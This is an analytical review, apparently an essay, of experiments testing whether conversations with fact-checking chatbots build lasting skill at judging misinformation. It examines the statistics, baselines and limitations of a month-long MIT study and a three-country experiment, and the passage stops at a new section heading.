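The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each item, the software searched Google for the headline and passed the results to the model along with the image. The researchers instructed the model to act as a forensic expert on news and AI-generated images, and to persuade the participant of the truth in simple language. If the participant was already right, the model reinforced the belief.

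In a small trial before the study, the chatbot got every item right when it had the search results and the image, but only 43% right with the image alone. Participants could not look things up themselves, and the model's instructions described the user as "not able to look up information or read your sources".

The researchers also made sure that the chatbot's verdicts would be correct. They picked 55 items at random, ran them through the system and removed the six that it misclassified. Its accuracy was therefore 89% on the original set but 100% on the 49 items that participants saw. Removing the errors makes sense in a study of learning, since participants would have learned the wrong lessons from wrong verdicts, but it makes the chatbot look more helpful than it would be in ordinary use.

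### Three results

Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by 22.4 percentage points in week 0, 15.3 in week 2 and 26.1 in week 4, an average of 21.3. When people began with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations. When they began with the right one, they kept it in nearly 99%. These figures imply that people judged about 73% of items correctly on their own and about 94% after the conversation.

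Those rates also allow a rough estimate of how removing the six items affected the gain. If people had deferred to wrong verdicts as often as to right ones, a chatbot with 89% accuracy would have raised their score by about 13 points instead of 21.

The study's best measure of lasting skill is unaided accuracy *before* each conversation, because in weeks 2 and 4 participants had not used the study's chatbot for about two weeks. Compared with week 0, this accuracy was 3.4 points higher in week 2 and 6.8 points lower in week 4. Chance could explain either change. The 95% confidence interval for the week-4 difference runs from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point gain.

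Unaided accuracy on unseen items, measured after each conversation, was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The drop is statistically significant, and the reported test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 24 points.

Almost all of that fall was on fake items, where accuracy fell by 12.9 points every two weeks, or about 26 points over the month. On real items, it fell by 1.5 points every two weeks, which could easily be due to chance. People seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, at least on the items they saw. They hadn't simply become more trusting, because they didn't also accept more real items.

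The table shows all three results as points above or below unaided accuracy at the start of the study. The text of the paper does not give the first after-chat score relative to that baseline, so the table shows it as *x*.

| | Week 0 | Week 2 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, before the conversation | 0 | +3.4 | −6.8 |
| Same items, after the conversation | +22.4 | +18.7 | +19.3 |
| Alone, on unseen items after the conversation | *x* | not given | *x* − 15.3 |

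The gain was largest in week 4, but it seems to have exceeded the week-0 gain only because people started with lower accuracy. They ended the week-4 conversations slightly less accurate than they had ended the week-0 ones (second row of the table). Rani and colleagues suggest instead that the chatbot's persuasive effect may have grown over time.

### What does the 15-point fall compare?

Unaided performance on new items fell by 6.8 percentage points between the start of the study and week 4, a change that was not significant. MIT News reported a decline of 15 points "compared to before the study started", but the 15.3-point fall is measured from a later score, taken after participants had already discussed four items with the chatbot. The figure is easy to misread because the paper's abstract gives it without its baseline.

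(The number 15.3 is also confusing because it appears three times in the results. It is the assisted gain in week 2, the lower end of the interval for the before-chat scores, and the fall in the after-chat scores.)

The wording in MIT News would be right only if *x* were zero, meaning that people did equally well on new items before and after their first conversation. The researchers planned to test this difference in every session and describe it as one of their two main tests. The study's public code, in MIT Media Lab's *Dialogues with AI and Misinformation Discernment*, lists it among the outputs, but the text of the paper gives a figure only for the other main test, the assisted gain.

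The value of *x* matters because it decides what the fall means:

- If *x* is 0, people gained nothing from the first conversations, and by the end of the study their after-chat score was 15.3 points below where they had started.
- If *x* is +8.5, the first conversations gave people a temporary boost. By week 4 the boost had gone, and they did as well after the conversations as they had done before them on the same day.
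- If *x* is +15.3, people ended the study exactly where they had started, and the whole "decline" is the loss of an early benefit.

A value near zero seems most likely, because accuracy on new items in the pilot was almost the same as at the start (p = 0.88). But the pilot used different items and shorter conversations, and with 80 people judging four items each, it could easily have missed a change of several points.

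Whatever *x* is, the table shows that the after-chat score, relative to the before-chat score on the same day, was 8.5 points worse in week 4 than in week 0 (15.3 minus 6.8). Rani and colleagues argue that because after-chat accuracy fell more steeply than before-chat accuracy, some of the damage must happen within a session and recover between sessions.

The difference between the two falls is too uncertain to support that. Each fall has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 6 points. Its 95% interval runs from roughly a 21-point worsening to a 4-point improvement. The falls may well be the same size, even though only one is statistically significant.

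Averaging the two gives a decline of about 11 points in unaided accuracy. Chance would not easily produce a decline that large, so something probably changed between week 0 and week 4. It could have been the participants' skill, their effort or the difficulty of the items.

Other accounts of the study claim more than its design supports. The MIT Media Lab project page describes the fall in after-chat scores more accurately, but adds that some people got worse "the more they used AI chatbots". Everyone had the same three sessions, so the study did not compare different amounts of use. Mansoor's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* refers to assistants like Claude and ChatGPT, but the study tested one purpose-built chatbot. It also measured only judgements of headlines and images, which are a small part of critical thinking.

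### What could people learn from the conversations?

One published conversation is about an AI-generated image of the World Economic Forum, which holds an annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. The caption described the forum as a gathering of the world's wealthiest "to discuss further exploitation of global financial systems". The participant rated it fake, with a confidence of 60.

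The chatbot said it understood the participant's scepticism and described the forum as a platform for discussing issues such as inequality and sustainability. The participant asked for more about the forum, then asked who led it, how much its founder Klaus Schwab was worth, why he had started it, what good it had done and whether it had a political motive. The chatbot answered every question except the one about Schwab's wealth. It called the forum neutral and listed an anti-corruption initiative among the forum's achievements. At the end, the participant again answered "fake", now with a confidence of 75.

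The participant became more confident in a correct answer, and Rani and colleagues present this as an example of evidence-based dialogue improving detection. But the chatbot never said that the item was fake, mentioned the image or explained how to check where it came from. All six of the participant's questions were about the forum, and the chatbot did not redirect the conversation.

The caption is loaded in a way that news captions usually aren't, and a reader could learn to be wary of that, but the chatbot did not point it out. Instead, it described the forum favourably, much as the forum might describe itself. A reader who concluded that a hostile caption is false when the organisation's stated aims are good would have learned a bad rule, one that would lead her to reject accurate reports of wrongdoing.

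In another published conversation, a participant thought that a genuine photograph of voting in a village in Kyrgyzstan was fake, because the soldiers in it made the scene look staged. The chatbot said that credible outlets such as the *New York Times* had reported the vote, and that soldiers often guard polling stations. The participant switched to "real" with a confidence of 100. This time the chatbot used a method, checking whether a reliable outlet had covered the event, but it did the checking itself and the participant could only take its word for the result.

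The researchers chose these two conversations from about 800 as illustrations, so they may not be typical. But the wider analysis suggests that the missing discussion of the image was common. The chatbot directed attention to visual faults in only 23% of the cases the researchers analysed. That seems low, given that the chatbot was told to act as an expert on generated images and the images in the fake items were generated.

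### Did some kinds of conversation work better?

Rani and colleagues had a language model label each conversation for 21 strategies, such as asking guiding questions or comparing the claim with known facts. They then correlated each strategy with accuracy on fake items to find out which were associated with better judgement. A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

| What the chatbot did | Accuracy before the conversation | Accuracy on the items discussed | Accuracy on unseen items afterwards |
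|---|---|---|---|
| Asked guiding questions | **+0.46** | −0.18 | **+0.29** |
| Compared the claim with known facts | **−0.40** | – | −0.23 |
| Asked how confident the person was | – | −0.11 | **−0.42** |
| Played devil's advocate | – | **−0.56** | −0.24 |
| Pointed to possible faults in the image | – | +0.23 | +0.18 |

(Bold figures are statistically significant. A dash means that the text gives no figure.)

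Guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation but higher accuracy afterwards. The team therefore advises that a chatbot should be a coach and not a crutch. In MIT News, Danry says that assistants that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at helping people learn.

The evidence for this is weak. The reported counts and percentages imply that each correlation was calculated from only 48 units, fewer than the 67 participants and far fewer than the conversations. The paper doesn't explain what these units are. With so few units, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.29 runs from about 0.01 to 0.53, so the relationship could be fairly strong or almost absent. The chatbot also asked guiding questions in 40 of the 48 units, so the result depends on how the other eight differed.

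Some of the correlations could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested so many. With 21 strategies and three accuracy scores, they could have calculated up to 63 correlations on fakes alone, although they left out strategies that were very rare or nearly universal. If no strategy mattered, about three of 63 would still be significant by chance. The researchers report nine, so the patterns are probably not all flukes. But the correlation between guiding questions and later accuracy (p = 0.047) would not be significant after any standard correction for the number of tests. The negative correlation for confidence questions (p = 0.003) is stronger evidence, but it too would narrowly miss the usual threshold after a correction for 21 tests.

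A further problem is that six of the nine significant correlations are with accuracy *before* the conversation, which the conversation can't have improved. Guiding questions, for example, correlate more strongly with how well people judged fakes before talking to the chatbot (0.46) than afterwards (0.29).

Rani and colleagues read the earlier correlation as a sign of learning over the four weeks. That is possible, since the before-chat scores in weeks 2 and 4 came after previous conversations. But it seems at least as likely that people's accuracy shaped the conversation, because the chatbot had instructions to argue with people who were wrong and reinforce those who were right. It would present facts and announce the answer to someone who had wrongly accepted a fake, but had little to do except ask questions if the person had already spotted it. That would explain why comparing claims with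 known facts (−0.40) and giving away the answer at the start (−0.31) were both associated with lower accuracy beforehand. If people who judge well also tend to get more questions, guiding questions would predict later accuracy even if they taught nothing.

The evidence for "deep probing" is even weaker, although MIT News lists it with guiding questions as a strategy linked to better detection later on. Its correlation with later accuracy was 0.19, which is not significant, and only four of the 48 units lacked it. MIT News describes it as offering gently persuasive statements when a user veers away from the right answer, but in the paper it means asking follow-up questions that build on the user's replies.

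None of this shows that Danry is wrong about asking and telling. To test the idea, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks or one that tells.

### Did people come to rely on the chatbot?

Rani and colleagues also searched the conversations for words and phrases that signal agreement, independent thinking or questioning. The rate of agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4, though a caption in the paper gives the starting figure as 23.0%. Signs of independent thinking stayed around 7%. The researchers think this pattern is consistent with growing over-reliance.

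The agreement score is a crude measure of deference. It counts words such as "yes", "okay", "alright" and "I see" as agreement. The chatbot often ended its replies by asking whether they had helped to clarify the situation, and a participant who politely said yes would count as agreeing. So would the participant who ended the conversation about Davos with "Alright!", who had been right from the start and had disputed nothing. More agreement could mean deference, but it could also mean that people had learned how to end a conversation. And since the chatbot was right about every item, agreeing with it was usually correct.

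Participants' questioning rose from 12.8% in week 0 to 17.7% in week 2, then slipped to 15.6% in week 4. These figures don't fit well with the move from active questioning to passive agreement that Rani and colleagues describe, because questioning ended higher than it began and the late dip was not significant. The chatbot's questioning of participants fell from 36% to about 25% by week 2 and stayed there. If being asked questions helps people learn, participants were getting less of that help later in the study.

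After each session, participants also described in their own words whether the AI had taught them anything and how they had been thinking. Two researchers compared the answers from weeks 0 and 4 and sorted all 67 people into five types:

| Type | People | How their answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Learners | 18 (27%) | From scepticism about the AI to saying it had taught them |
| Persistent Self-Reliant Learners | 15 (22%) | Relied on their own judgement throughout and used the AI to confirm it |
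| Dependency Developers | 14 (21%) | From active effort to letting the AI do the checking |
| Consistently Collaborative Learners | 12 (18%) | Positive about the AI throughout |
| Growing Skeptics | 8 (12%) | From openness to saying that it had taught them little |

The boundaries between the types are not very clear. The same two answers from one participant, P48, illustrate both the Growing Skeptics and the Dependency Developers. In week 0, P48 said that the chatbot had offered useful ideas. By week 4, P48 said that it hadn't taught them much about the context of the images, and that it had done the checking while P48 was "fairly passive in this process". The later answer could fit either group. Another participant, P6, appears among both the Growing Skeptics and the Persistent Self-Reliant Learners.

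A bigger limitation is that the paper does not report accuracy for each type of participant. The decline in performance it cites is the average for all 67 people, but Rani and colleagues write that the Progressive Learners felt they were improving while their performance declined. MIT News repeats this as a finding about roughly a quarter of participants. The Progressive Learners may have declined more than the rest, less, or not at all. The published results also don't show whether the "dependent" fifth did worse alone than the self-reliant fifth.

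The answers do hint at what people took away. P17, a Progressive Learner, said in week 4 that the AI had taught them to cross-check several credible sources, and that a story found on only one site was probably false. This is sensible advice, and fact-checkers do much the same, but it only works for someone who can search. Participants who saw only an unfamiliar headline and image could not apply it. Some people may have learned a habit that would help them at home but that the study's test could not detect.

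### Could something other than the chatbot have caused the fall?

The study's most serious weakness is that it lacked a no-AI control, so nobody can tell how much accuracy would have fallen anyway.

Harder items in week 4 are one possible cause of the fall. The researchers spread their 49 items over the three sessions and do not describe rotating the sets. If they divided the items evenly, each session drew on about 16, of which perhaps eight were fake. Two or three unusually convincing fakes in week 4 could then account for much of the fall. Harder items would also fit the drop in before-chat scores and the slightly lower final scores in the assisted phase. The statistical tests don't account for differences in item difficulty between weeks.

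The scores are also based on few judgements. The reported statistics imply that the analysis of after-chat accuracy used about 660 answers, or ten per person over the whole month. About half of those were on fakes, so each session tested a typical participant's ability to spot a fake with only one or two items.

Boredom and tiredness may also have lowered accuracy. By the time participants reached the unseen items, they had exchanged about 36 rounds of messages with a chatbot, and by week 4 they were doing so for the third time, for $8. Rani and colleagues accept that fatigue may have contributed, but it doesn't obviously explain why accuracy fell only on fake items. Careless answers should lower accuracy on real items too, and the participants who tired in the experiment by Loth and colleagues leaned towards answering "fake", which would have raised accuracy on fake items here.

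The same 67 people appear in all three sessions, so a change in who took part can't have produced the decline. But more than a third of the recruits are missing from the analysis, and those who remain may be more patient or more conscientious than most people.

Rani and colleagues list the small set of items, the American and British sample, the four-week span and the absence of a no-AI group as limitations. They write that such a group would help to show whether people got worse because their skills had degraded or because they relied on AI. The problem is more serious than that, because both explanations assume that the chatbot caused the decline, which the study has not established without a control group. The abstract nevertheless concludes that AI "ultimately degrades long-term misinformation detection abilities".

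The study may have included a second condition whose data would help explain the decline. The paper describes only one condition, the persuasive chatbot, but the public code includes a comparison of two. The paper also reports 1,512 ratings in each phase, whereas 67 people judging 12 items each would give 804. It would take 126 people to produce 1,512 ratings, so the total may include participants from a second condition. The code's documentation doesn't say what that condition was, but in the pilot the team had said it wanted to test an AI designed to encourage critical thinking. A second chatbot group would not replace a no-AI group, but if both groups saw the same items on the same schedule and only one declined, hard items or boredom would be unlikely explanations.

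The published results are fairly clear that three sessions of conversation did not teach people much. If they had, before-chat scores should have risen, but the interval for those scores includes only gains of less than 2 points. Harder items or boredom could have lowered scores and hidden a benefit, but nothing in the data suggests this. The evidence that chatbot use harmed unaided judgement is much weaker. The only significant decline is measured from a baseline test taken after the first conversations, it is based on a small number of fakes, and there was no control group.

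## Does one conversation with a fact-checking chatbot leave a skill a week later?

The three-country experiment by Jaidka and colleagues had a control group, which the month-long study lacked. Its fakes were authentic photographs with false captions, as in the airport example. People discussed several such images with a chatbot in a single session, then judged images without it about a week later. The chatbot slightly improved their judgement during the session, but the gain had probably disappeared a week later. It is less clear whether they ended up worse at judging images than people who had never used it.

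### Four groups in three countries

The researchers recruited people from online survey panels in the United States in October 2024, shortly before the presidential election, and in India and Singapore in early 2025. They registered their design and main analyses in advance, then randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups:

- The *control* group saw unrelated news and received no corrections.
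- The *links* group received links to sources, without any explanation.
- The *text* group, an active control, read a written fact-check.
- The *chatbot* group worked through a five-step Socratic dialogue.

Americans and Singaporeans saw six images with captions, and Indians saw two or three out of six. Participants rated each claim from 1 to 5 for how truthful it seemed and again for how fake it seemed. The researchers reversed the fake rating for true claims and the truthful rating for false ones, then averaged the two, so a higher score always meant a more accurate judgement. They call a person's average over all claims discernment, and someone who answered 3 to everything would score 3.

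This measure is much the same as the usual discernment score when there are equal numbers of true and false items, but if most items were false, people could score higher just by being more suspicious. Jaidka and colleagues don't report the mix of true and false items. Their account of the materials calls all six items fake, but their scoring rules also cover true items. Some of the gains could therefore come from greater suspicion.

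### Five steps on one photograph

The chatbot's method came from Sniffer, a model that Qi, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained to detect out-of-context images. Sniffer handles both images and text, and it makes two checks. The internal check looks for contradictions between the picture and the caption, such as a caption that names the wrong person. The external check finds web pages where the picture has appeared before and compares their text with the caption. The model combines the results into a verdict with an explanation. It classified 88% of the items correctly in a large benchmark of genuine and mismatched news photographs.

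That score does not apply to the chatbot in the experiment. For the live conversations, Jaidka and colleagues turned the two checks into a script and ran it on Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model that processes text but not images.

One of the American items was a photograph of a 2020 parade in Ohio, where members of the Amish, a traditional Christian community, showed their support for Donald Trump. The false caption claimed that more than 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. A published conversation about it followed the five steps roughly like this:

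1. *Compare the picture with the caption.* The chatbot asked the participant to describe the picture, including any signs or landmarks, and then to explain why it seemed to match the claim. The participant replied vaguely that it was a good topic.
2. *Compare the caption with the evidence.* The chatbot gave a link to the original article and an excerpt, which explained that the parade took place in Ohio in 2020 and was unrelated to voter registration in Pennsylvania. It asked how the claim related to the article. The participant said that the marchers supported Trump and carried American flags.
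3. *Check the source.* The chatbot quoted the original caption and asked whether the claim mentioned the same state and year. The participant answered that many Amish people live in Ohio, which made the march "more truthful".
4. *Weigh the evidence.* The chatbot pointed out the mismatch itself and asked what might explain it. The participant said only that many different people had given a lot of information.
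5. *Sum up.* The chatbot concluded that the claim was probably misleading, because the caption took the photograph out of context.

The chatbot asked a question at almost every step, but it did nearly all the checking. By the second step, it had provided the original article and revealed that the picture came from another state and year. It never explained how to trace a photograph, for example with a reverse image search. A week later, this participant would face unfamiliar pictures without their original captions. Anyone who had learned only to compare two captions would have had little basis for judging them.

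In a published Indian conversation, the researchers had paired a photograph of trains in Singapore with a political taunt asking how the metro could have reached India's cities if employment hadn't increased. The chatbot ended by noting that the original caption was unrelated to the claim, but it never called the claim true, false or misleading, although the script required a verdict. Because the claim was a rhetorical question, it's also hard to know what people meant when they rated it as truthful.

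Many participants probably didn't get through all five steps. The researchers count anyone who had at least one exchange with the chatbot as taking part, which at least 98% of the chatbot group did in every country. But the logs contain 12,912 messages in 3,823 conversations, an average of 3.4. Even if that total excludes the chatbot's own messages, the average conversation was shorter than those of the American participant, who sent five replies, and the Indian participant, who sent four. In Singapore, the median time on the fact-checking step was under a minute. One participant there complained of waiting two minutes for a reply, and an American complained that the chatbot kept repeating itself.

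### What changed on the day?

Right after the session, the chatbot group averaged 3.27 on the five-point discernment scale and the control group averaged 3.21, a difference of 0.097 standard deviations (p = .023). In a second analysis, which used every rating separately instead of one average per person, the gain was 0.073 points (p = .005). Links and text produced no significant gain (0.019 and 0.042 standard deviations).

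Even the chatbot group scored only just above the midpoint of the scale, although its members had just seen where the photographs came from. In an earlier test of Sniffer that Jaidka and colleagues cite, users who had wrongly accepted an image changed their minds in 87% of cases after reading the detector's explanation. The short conversations may explain some of the difference between the two results, and so may the captions, since a person can accept that a photograph is from somewhere else and still believe the claim. One Indian participant told the chatbot that the image might be different but the reasons for workers' poverty were the same.

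The experiment doesn't clearly show that conversation worked better than text. The chatbot group's gain was significant and the text group's was not, but that doesn't establish a difference between them, and Jaidka and colleagues don't report a direct test. The two groups' averages differ by 0.034 points, which chance could easily explain. In the analysis of individual ratings, the gap is 0.056 points, which would be borderline significant.

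All three interventions made people less willing to share false claims, by 0.12 standard deviations for links and the chatbot and 0.11 for text, or about 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The effect is statistically stronger than the gain in discernment, but it may have little to do with the corrections. Before the final ratings, the researchers told the three treated groups that they had seen "many true and false news" items. That reminder alone could make people more cautious, which would explain why a link worked as well as a conversation. The researchers left true items out of this measure, so people may also have become less willing to share accurate news.

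In the United States, no intervention significantly reduced sharing. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that the election may have contributed. Americans in the control group were also less willing to share false claims (2.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 in India), which left the interventions less room to reduce sharing.

### What was left after a week?

About half of the participants came back. The researchers calculated a difference-in-differences for each treated group from two baselines, both based on ratings that people gave after the corrections in the first session. A negative result could therefore reflect either fading or harm, so the table adds each group's initial gain to its later change:

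| | Gain over control on the day | Later change relative to control | Approximate standing after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | +0.004 | +0.017 | +0.02 |
| Text | +0.017 | −0.014 | 0.00 |
| Chatbot | +0.073 | −0.100 | −0.03 |

(All figures are points on the five-point scale, pooled across the three countries.)

The chatbot group gained about 0.07 points and then lost 0.10, which leaves it close to the control group, about 0.03 points below. That gap is much too small to be evidence of harm, given an uncertainty of roughly 0.1 points in either direction. It is also approximate, because the initial gain was measured in all participants and the later loss only in those who returned.

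Even the loss is uncertain (p = .090). Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.22 points, three times what the chatbot group had gained, to a further gain of 0.02. Fading is the most likely explanation, but the pooled result does not establish it.

An advantage that lasted in full would give a difference-in-differences of zero, because the baseline already includes it. The links and text groups had results close to zero, so they seem to have kept what little they had gained. Jaidka and colleagues nonetheless write that no group's advantage persisted, partly because none had a significantly positive difference-in-differences.

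The researchers also argue that the loss grew as the correction became richer, from links to text to conversation. But the initial gains follow the same order, so the chatbot group, which lost the most, also had the most to lose. The difference between links and text is also far smaller than its margin of error, so only the chatbot group shows any sign of a decline.

The experiment was large, but not large enough to reliably detect an effect this small. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends calculating the smallest effect that a completed study could reliably detect. The pooled estimate for the chatbot has a standard error of 0.059, so at the usual standard of 80% power, that smallest effect is about 0.17 points, more than twice the initial gain. If the chatbot's entire benefit had vanished and nothing else had changed, the study would probably not have detected the loss.

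Jaidka and colleagues instead calculated power from the effects they had observed, getting 49% for the pooled result, 92% for one result in India and 69% for one in Singapore. They treat the high figures as evidence that the national results are "real detections, not lucky noise". This reasoning is circular because, as *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains, power calculated in this way only restates the p-value, and a p-value of .05 always gives 50%. The three power figures can be calculated from the p-values alone, which are .052, .0008 and .015.

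### Does the Indian result show harm?

The best evidence that the chatbot left people worse off comes from India, but the size of the decline depends heavily on the baseline. The chatbot group's discernment fell by 0.163 points relative to the control group (p = .075) when measured from people's average over all the items in the first session, and by 0.528 points (p = .0008) when measured from the last false item alone. Jaidka and colleagues emphasise the second figure, usually reporting it as −0.378 standard deviations.

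Adding the chatbot group's initial gain of roughly 0.06 to the first figure puts the group about 0.1 points below the control group. This deficit is larger than in the pooled data, but still within the range of chance.

The second figure is harder to dismiss. Fading alone could explain it only if the chatbot had raised ratings of the last false item by half a point, around eight times its average effect in India. Jaidka and colleagues don't report the gain on that item, so readers can't check whether it was that large. Chance doesn't easily explain the figure either, because the p-value is low enough to remain significant after a standard correction for all 15 national estimates in the same table.

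But the links and text groups also declined on this baseline, by 0.24 and 0.26 points, even though neither had a chatbot. The researchers compare all three groups with the same control group, so if the controls happened to do unusually badly on their last item in the first session, their recovery a week later would make all three groups appear to decline. This could account for up to half of the chatbot group's decline. The remaining difference between the chatbot and text groups, about 0.27 points, would be much weaker statistically. The result also comes from comparatively few people (162 in the chatbot group and 156 controls), and according to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, significant results from small samples tend to overstate the true effect.

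Jaidka and colleagues also report that the Indian decline was about as large on claims the chatbot had never discussed. They call this "suggestive of a negative transfer effect", meaning that the conversation made people worse at judging new claims. However, the baseline comes from claims that people had just discussed with the chatbot. If the conversation helped only with those claims, scores on new claims would be below that baseline even though people's skill had not changed.

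A different analysis avoids the problem by not using a baseline. Partway through the second session, the researchers randomly assigned people to a new round of corrections. The main comparison uses only the items before that point, but they also checked whether the original assignment predicted scores on the items after it. In India, people who had used the chatbot a week earlier scored 0.116 points lower than controls (p = .086). In Singapore they scored 0.033 points lower (p = .78), and in the United States 0.417 points higher (p = .064). The Indian result is no better as evidence of harm than the American result is as evidence of lasting benefit, and both are more likely to be entirely or mostly noise.

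The researchers tested whether the chatbot's effect differed between countries and found no evidence that it did (p = .77). They reasonably use this to justify pooling the data, but it fits poorly with their claim that two distinct mechanisms were at work in India and Singapore. If the countries don't differ, the best estimate for India is close to the pooled one. The test could have missed a real difference, so harm in India remains possible. Harm would also fit Jaidka and colleagues' observation that an earlier hour-long media-literacy course there had no measurable benefit, though failing to help is quite different from causing harm.

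### Claims that people saw twice

Some of the items in the second session had also appeared in the first. These items test retention, not skill.

In Singapore, the chatbot group declined only on repeated items, by about 0.45 standard deviations relative to the control group (p = .015). On new items, all three treated groups did, if anything, slightly better than controls. The result is therefore no evidence that Singaporeans became worse at judging unfamiliar images. They may just have forgotten what the chatbot told them. The result is also based on only 113 people and would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

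The American data show the opposite pattern. All three treated groups improved relative to the control group on repeated items, by 0.45 to 0.58 points, but none did on new items. Jaidka and colleagues attribute this to a general benefit from seeing a claim twice. But the control group should have benefited too, so subtracting its change would have removed that effect. It's more likely that the treated groups remembered their corrections, or that the few controls who saw a repeated item did unusually badly. The near-identical p-values (.026 to .027) fit the second explanation particularly well.

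A contradiction in the paper makes these results harder to interpret. In one passage, the control group received the correct captions only after the second session, to avoid contaminating the retest. In another, every participant received them at the end of *each* session. If the second account is right, controls learned the answers after their first test and should have improved on repeated items a week later. The chatbot group would then appear to decline, as it did in Singapore, even if its members had forgotten nothing.

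### Thin tests and mismatched numbers

The retest was short, and many people may have judged only one image. The researchers list four possible items per country for the main comparison, but they refer to each participant's "Wave 2 item" in the singular. One image is a poor measure of a person's skill, but with hundreds of people in each group, the averages can still be informative.

Several of the reported sample sizes also disagree:

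- The headline figure of about 2,200 people matches the chatbot and control groups alone. Across all four groups, the researchers assigned nearly 4,300.
- They assigned 1,560 people in India. The table of participants' characteristics covers 1,344, and the immediate results imply about 1,780. The Indian chatbot group grew from 384 people at assignment to 446 in the analysis.
- The pooled follow-up covers 2,142 people, but the national samples add up to 2,046.
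- The number of logged conversations is 3,823 in one place and 6,280 in another.

Some of these discrepancies could be harmless, such as figures from different versions of the data. The Indian one is more worrying because the paper doesn't explain where an extra 62 members of the chatbot group came from, and random assignment makes groups comparable only if researchers analyse the people they assigned. India is also the only country with a sign of harm on new claims.

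Dropout is less of a concern, because there is no sign that the chatbot drove an unusual number of people away. In Singapore, the follow-up includes 44% of the chatbot group and 48% of the control group. In India, it includes 52% of the people originally assigned to the chatbot and 49% of those originally assigned to the control group.

### A companion experiment with larger gains

The weak results may mean that the chatbot taught people too little for a lasting effect to show. A related experiment from the same university makes that less likely, because its immediate gains were much larger. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 640 Americans to three groups. One group explored evidence about written claims with an AI system that let them choose what to examine, such as the source's record or the arguments on each side. Another received the system's verdict with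 supporting evidence. The third read unrelated news. Ten days later, people judged five of the same claims and five new ones without the system.

| Share of judgements correct | Just after the session | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored evidence with the AI | 84.1% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Received the AI's verdict | 85.2% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Read unrelated news | 58.2% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

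On the claims people had discussed, the AI groups' lead over the news group shrank from about 26 points to 8 or 9 because they had forgotten most of the corrections. On new claims, the AI groups showed neither a lead nor clear harm. This comparison uses each group's final scores, so it doesn't depend on a baseline. The 95% interval runs from about 10 points worse than the news group to 5 points better for the group that explored evidence, and from about 8 points worse to 8 points better for the group that received verdicts.

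Churina and colleagues later recruited a fourth group, whose members checked the claims themselves with any websites or tools they liked. This group got 77% of the new claims right, far more than the others. The researchers conclude that unaided practice is a better candidate for lasting improvement than AI assistance. But they didn't randomly assign people to this group alongside the others, and only 46% of its members returned, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. The researchers report that the group's lead over the AI groups remains after a pessimistic adjustment for dropout, but this adjustment doesn't account for the separate recruitment.

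The score is also surprising because the same group managed only 73% in the first session, when its members were free to search the web. Some of them may have kept searching during the retest, since the first session had asked them to. If so, they had kept a useful habit, but their score would not measure unaided judgement.

Some effects of an AI intervention can last a week or so. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) studied 5,432 registered American voters around the 2024 election, starting at about the same time as the American part of the three-country experiment. Nine in ten talked to a chatbot and the rest read an article. For the treated group, the chatbot or article refuted rumours about either voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls before people read them. Immediately afterwards, the treated group's belief in the rumours was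 0.32 points lower on an 11-point scale than that of people who received unrelated material, and it was still 0.20 points lower after the election. Their belief in rumours from the topic they had not covered was about half a point lower.

That result shows some transfer, but only between closely related claims. Every rumour was false and suggested that the election was vulnerable to fraud, so participants could have become more doubtful in general without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. The same is possible for the spillover from the conspiracy conversations. The experiments by Jaidka and colleagues and by Churina and colleagues were harder tests because their new claims covered a wider range of subjects.

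### How do the two main studies compare?

| | Month-long study | Three-country experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 67 analysed, all using the chatbot | Nearly 4,300 assigned, about a quarter of them to the chatbot |
| Comparison | The same people's earlier scores | People who received no correction, links or text |
| Chatbot's approach | Argued for the right answer | Asked questions, then gave a verdict |
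| Type of fake | AI-generated images with captions | Authentic photographs with false captions |
| Use of the chatbot | Three sessions over four weeks | One session |
| Gain on discussed items | 21 percentage points | 0.07 points on a five-point scale |
| Main unaided retest | At the start and end of later sessions | About a week after the only session |

Jaidka and colleagues' pooled model implies that, between the two sessions, the control group's discernment fell by 0.08 points in the United States and rose by 0.14 in India and 0.32 in Singapore. This group had received no correction, so the changes probably reflect differences in how hard the items were. Most of these changes are larger than any effect of the chatbot. Without a control group, the Singapore data would have looked like a substantial improvement in skill. The 15-point fall in the month-long study could be misleading in the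 same way, and Rani and colleagues have no comparable figure to check it against.

Jaidka and colleagues write that their three-country experiment replicates the direction of the month-long result, but it does so only loosely. In the month-long study, Rani and colleagues found a significant decline over three sessions, in tests that people took immediately after talking to the chatbot. The three-country experiment had nothing equivalent. Its retest most closely resembles the test at the start of the month-long study's second session, when people had used the chatbot once and then gone two weeks without it. That test showed no significant change either. Neither study detected a lasting skill after one session, and the later experiment does not confirm that chatbot use makes people worse at detecting misinformation.

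This result weakens the hope that asking questions is enough to solve the problem. Rani and colleagues called for tests of Socratic chatbots after their persuasive chatbot failed to teach people much, but the Socratic chatbot in this experiment left no clear skill either. The experiment didn't include a chatbot that told people the answer, so it can't show whether asking questions works better than giving answers. The published conversations also suggest that the chatbot asked questions without getting people to do the checking, so a better tutor might have had more success.

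The three-country experiment used only one short session, so it cannot show the effects of repeated use. Someone who consults a chatbot every day might gradually learn its methods, or might gradually stop checking claims herself. The month-long study followed repeated use but had no control group.

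## Why might help in the moment leave no skill, or weaken it?

Neither of the two main studies found that people judged new items better after talking to a chatbot, and in the month-long study unaided accuracy on fakes also fell. The lack of improvement and the decline may have different causes, since relying on help could keep people from learning a skill without weakening the skill they already have.

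### Why people might learn nothing

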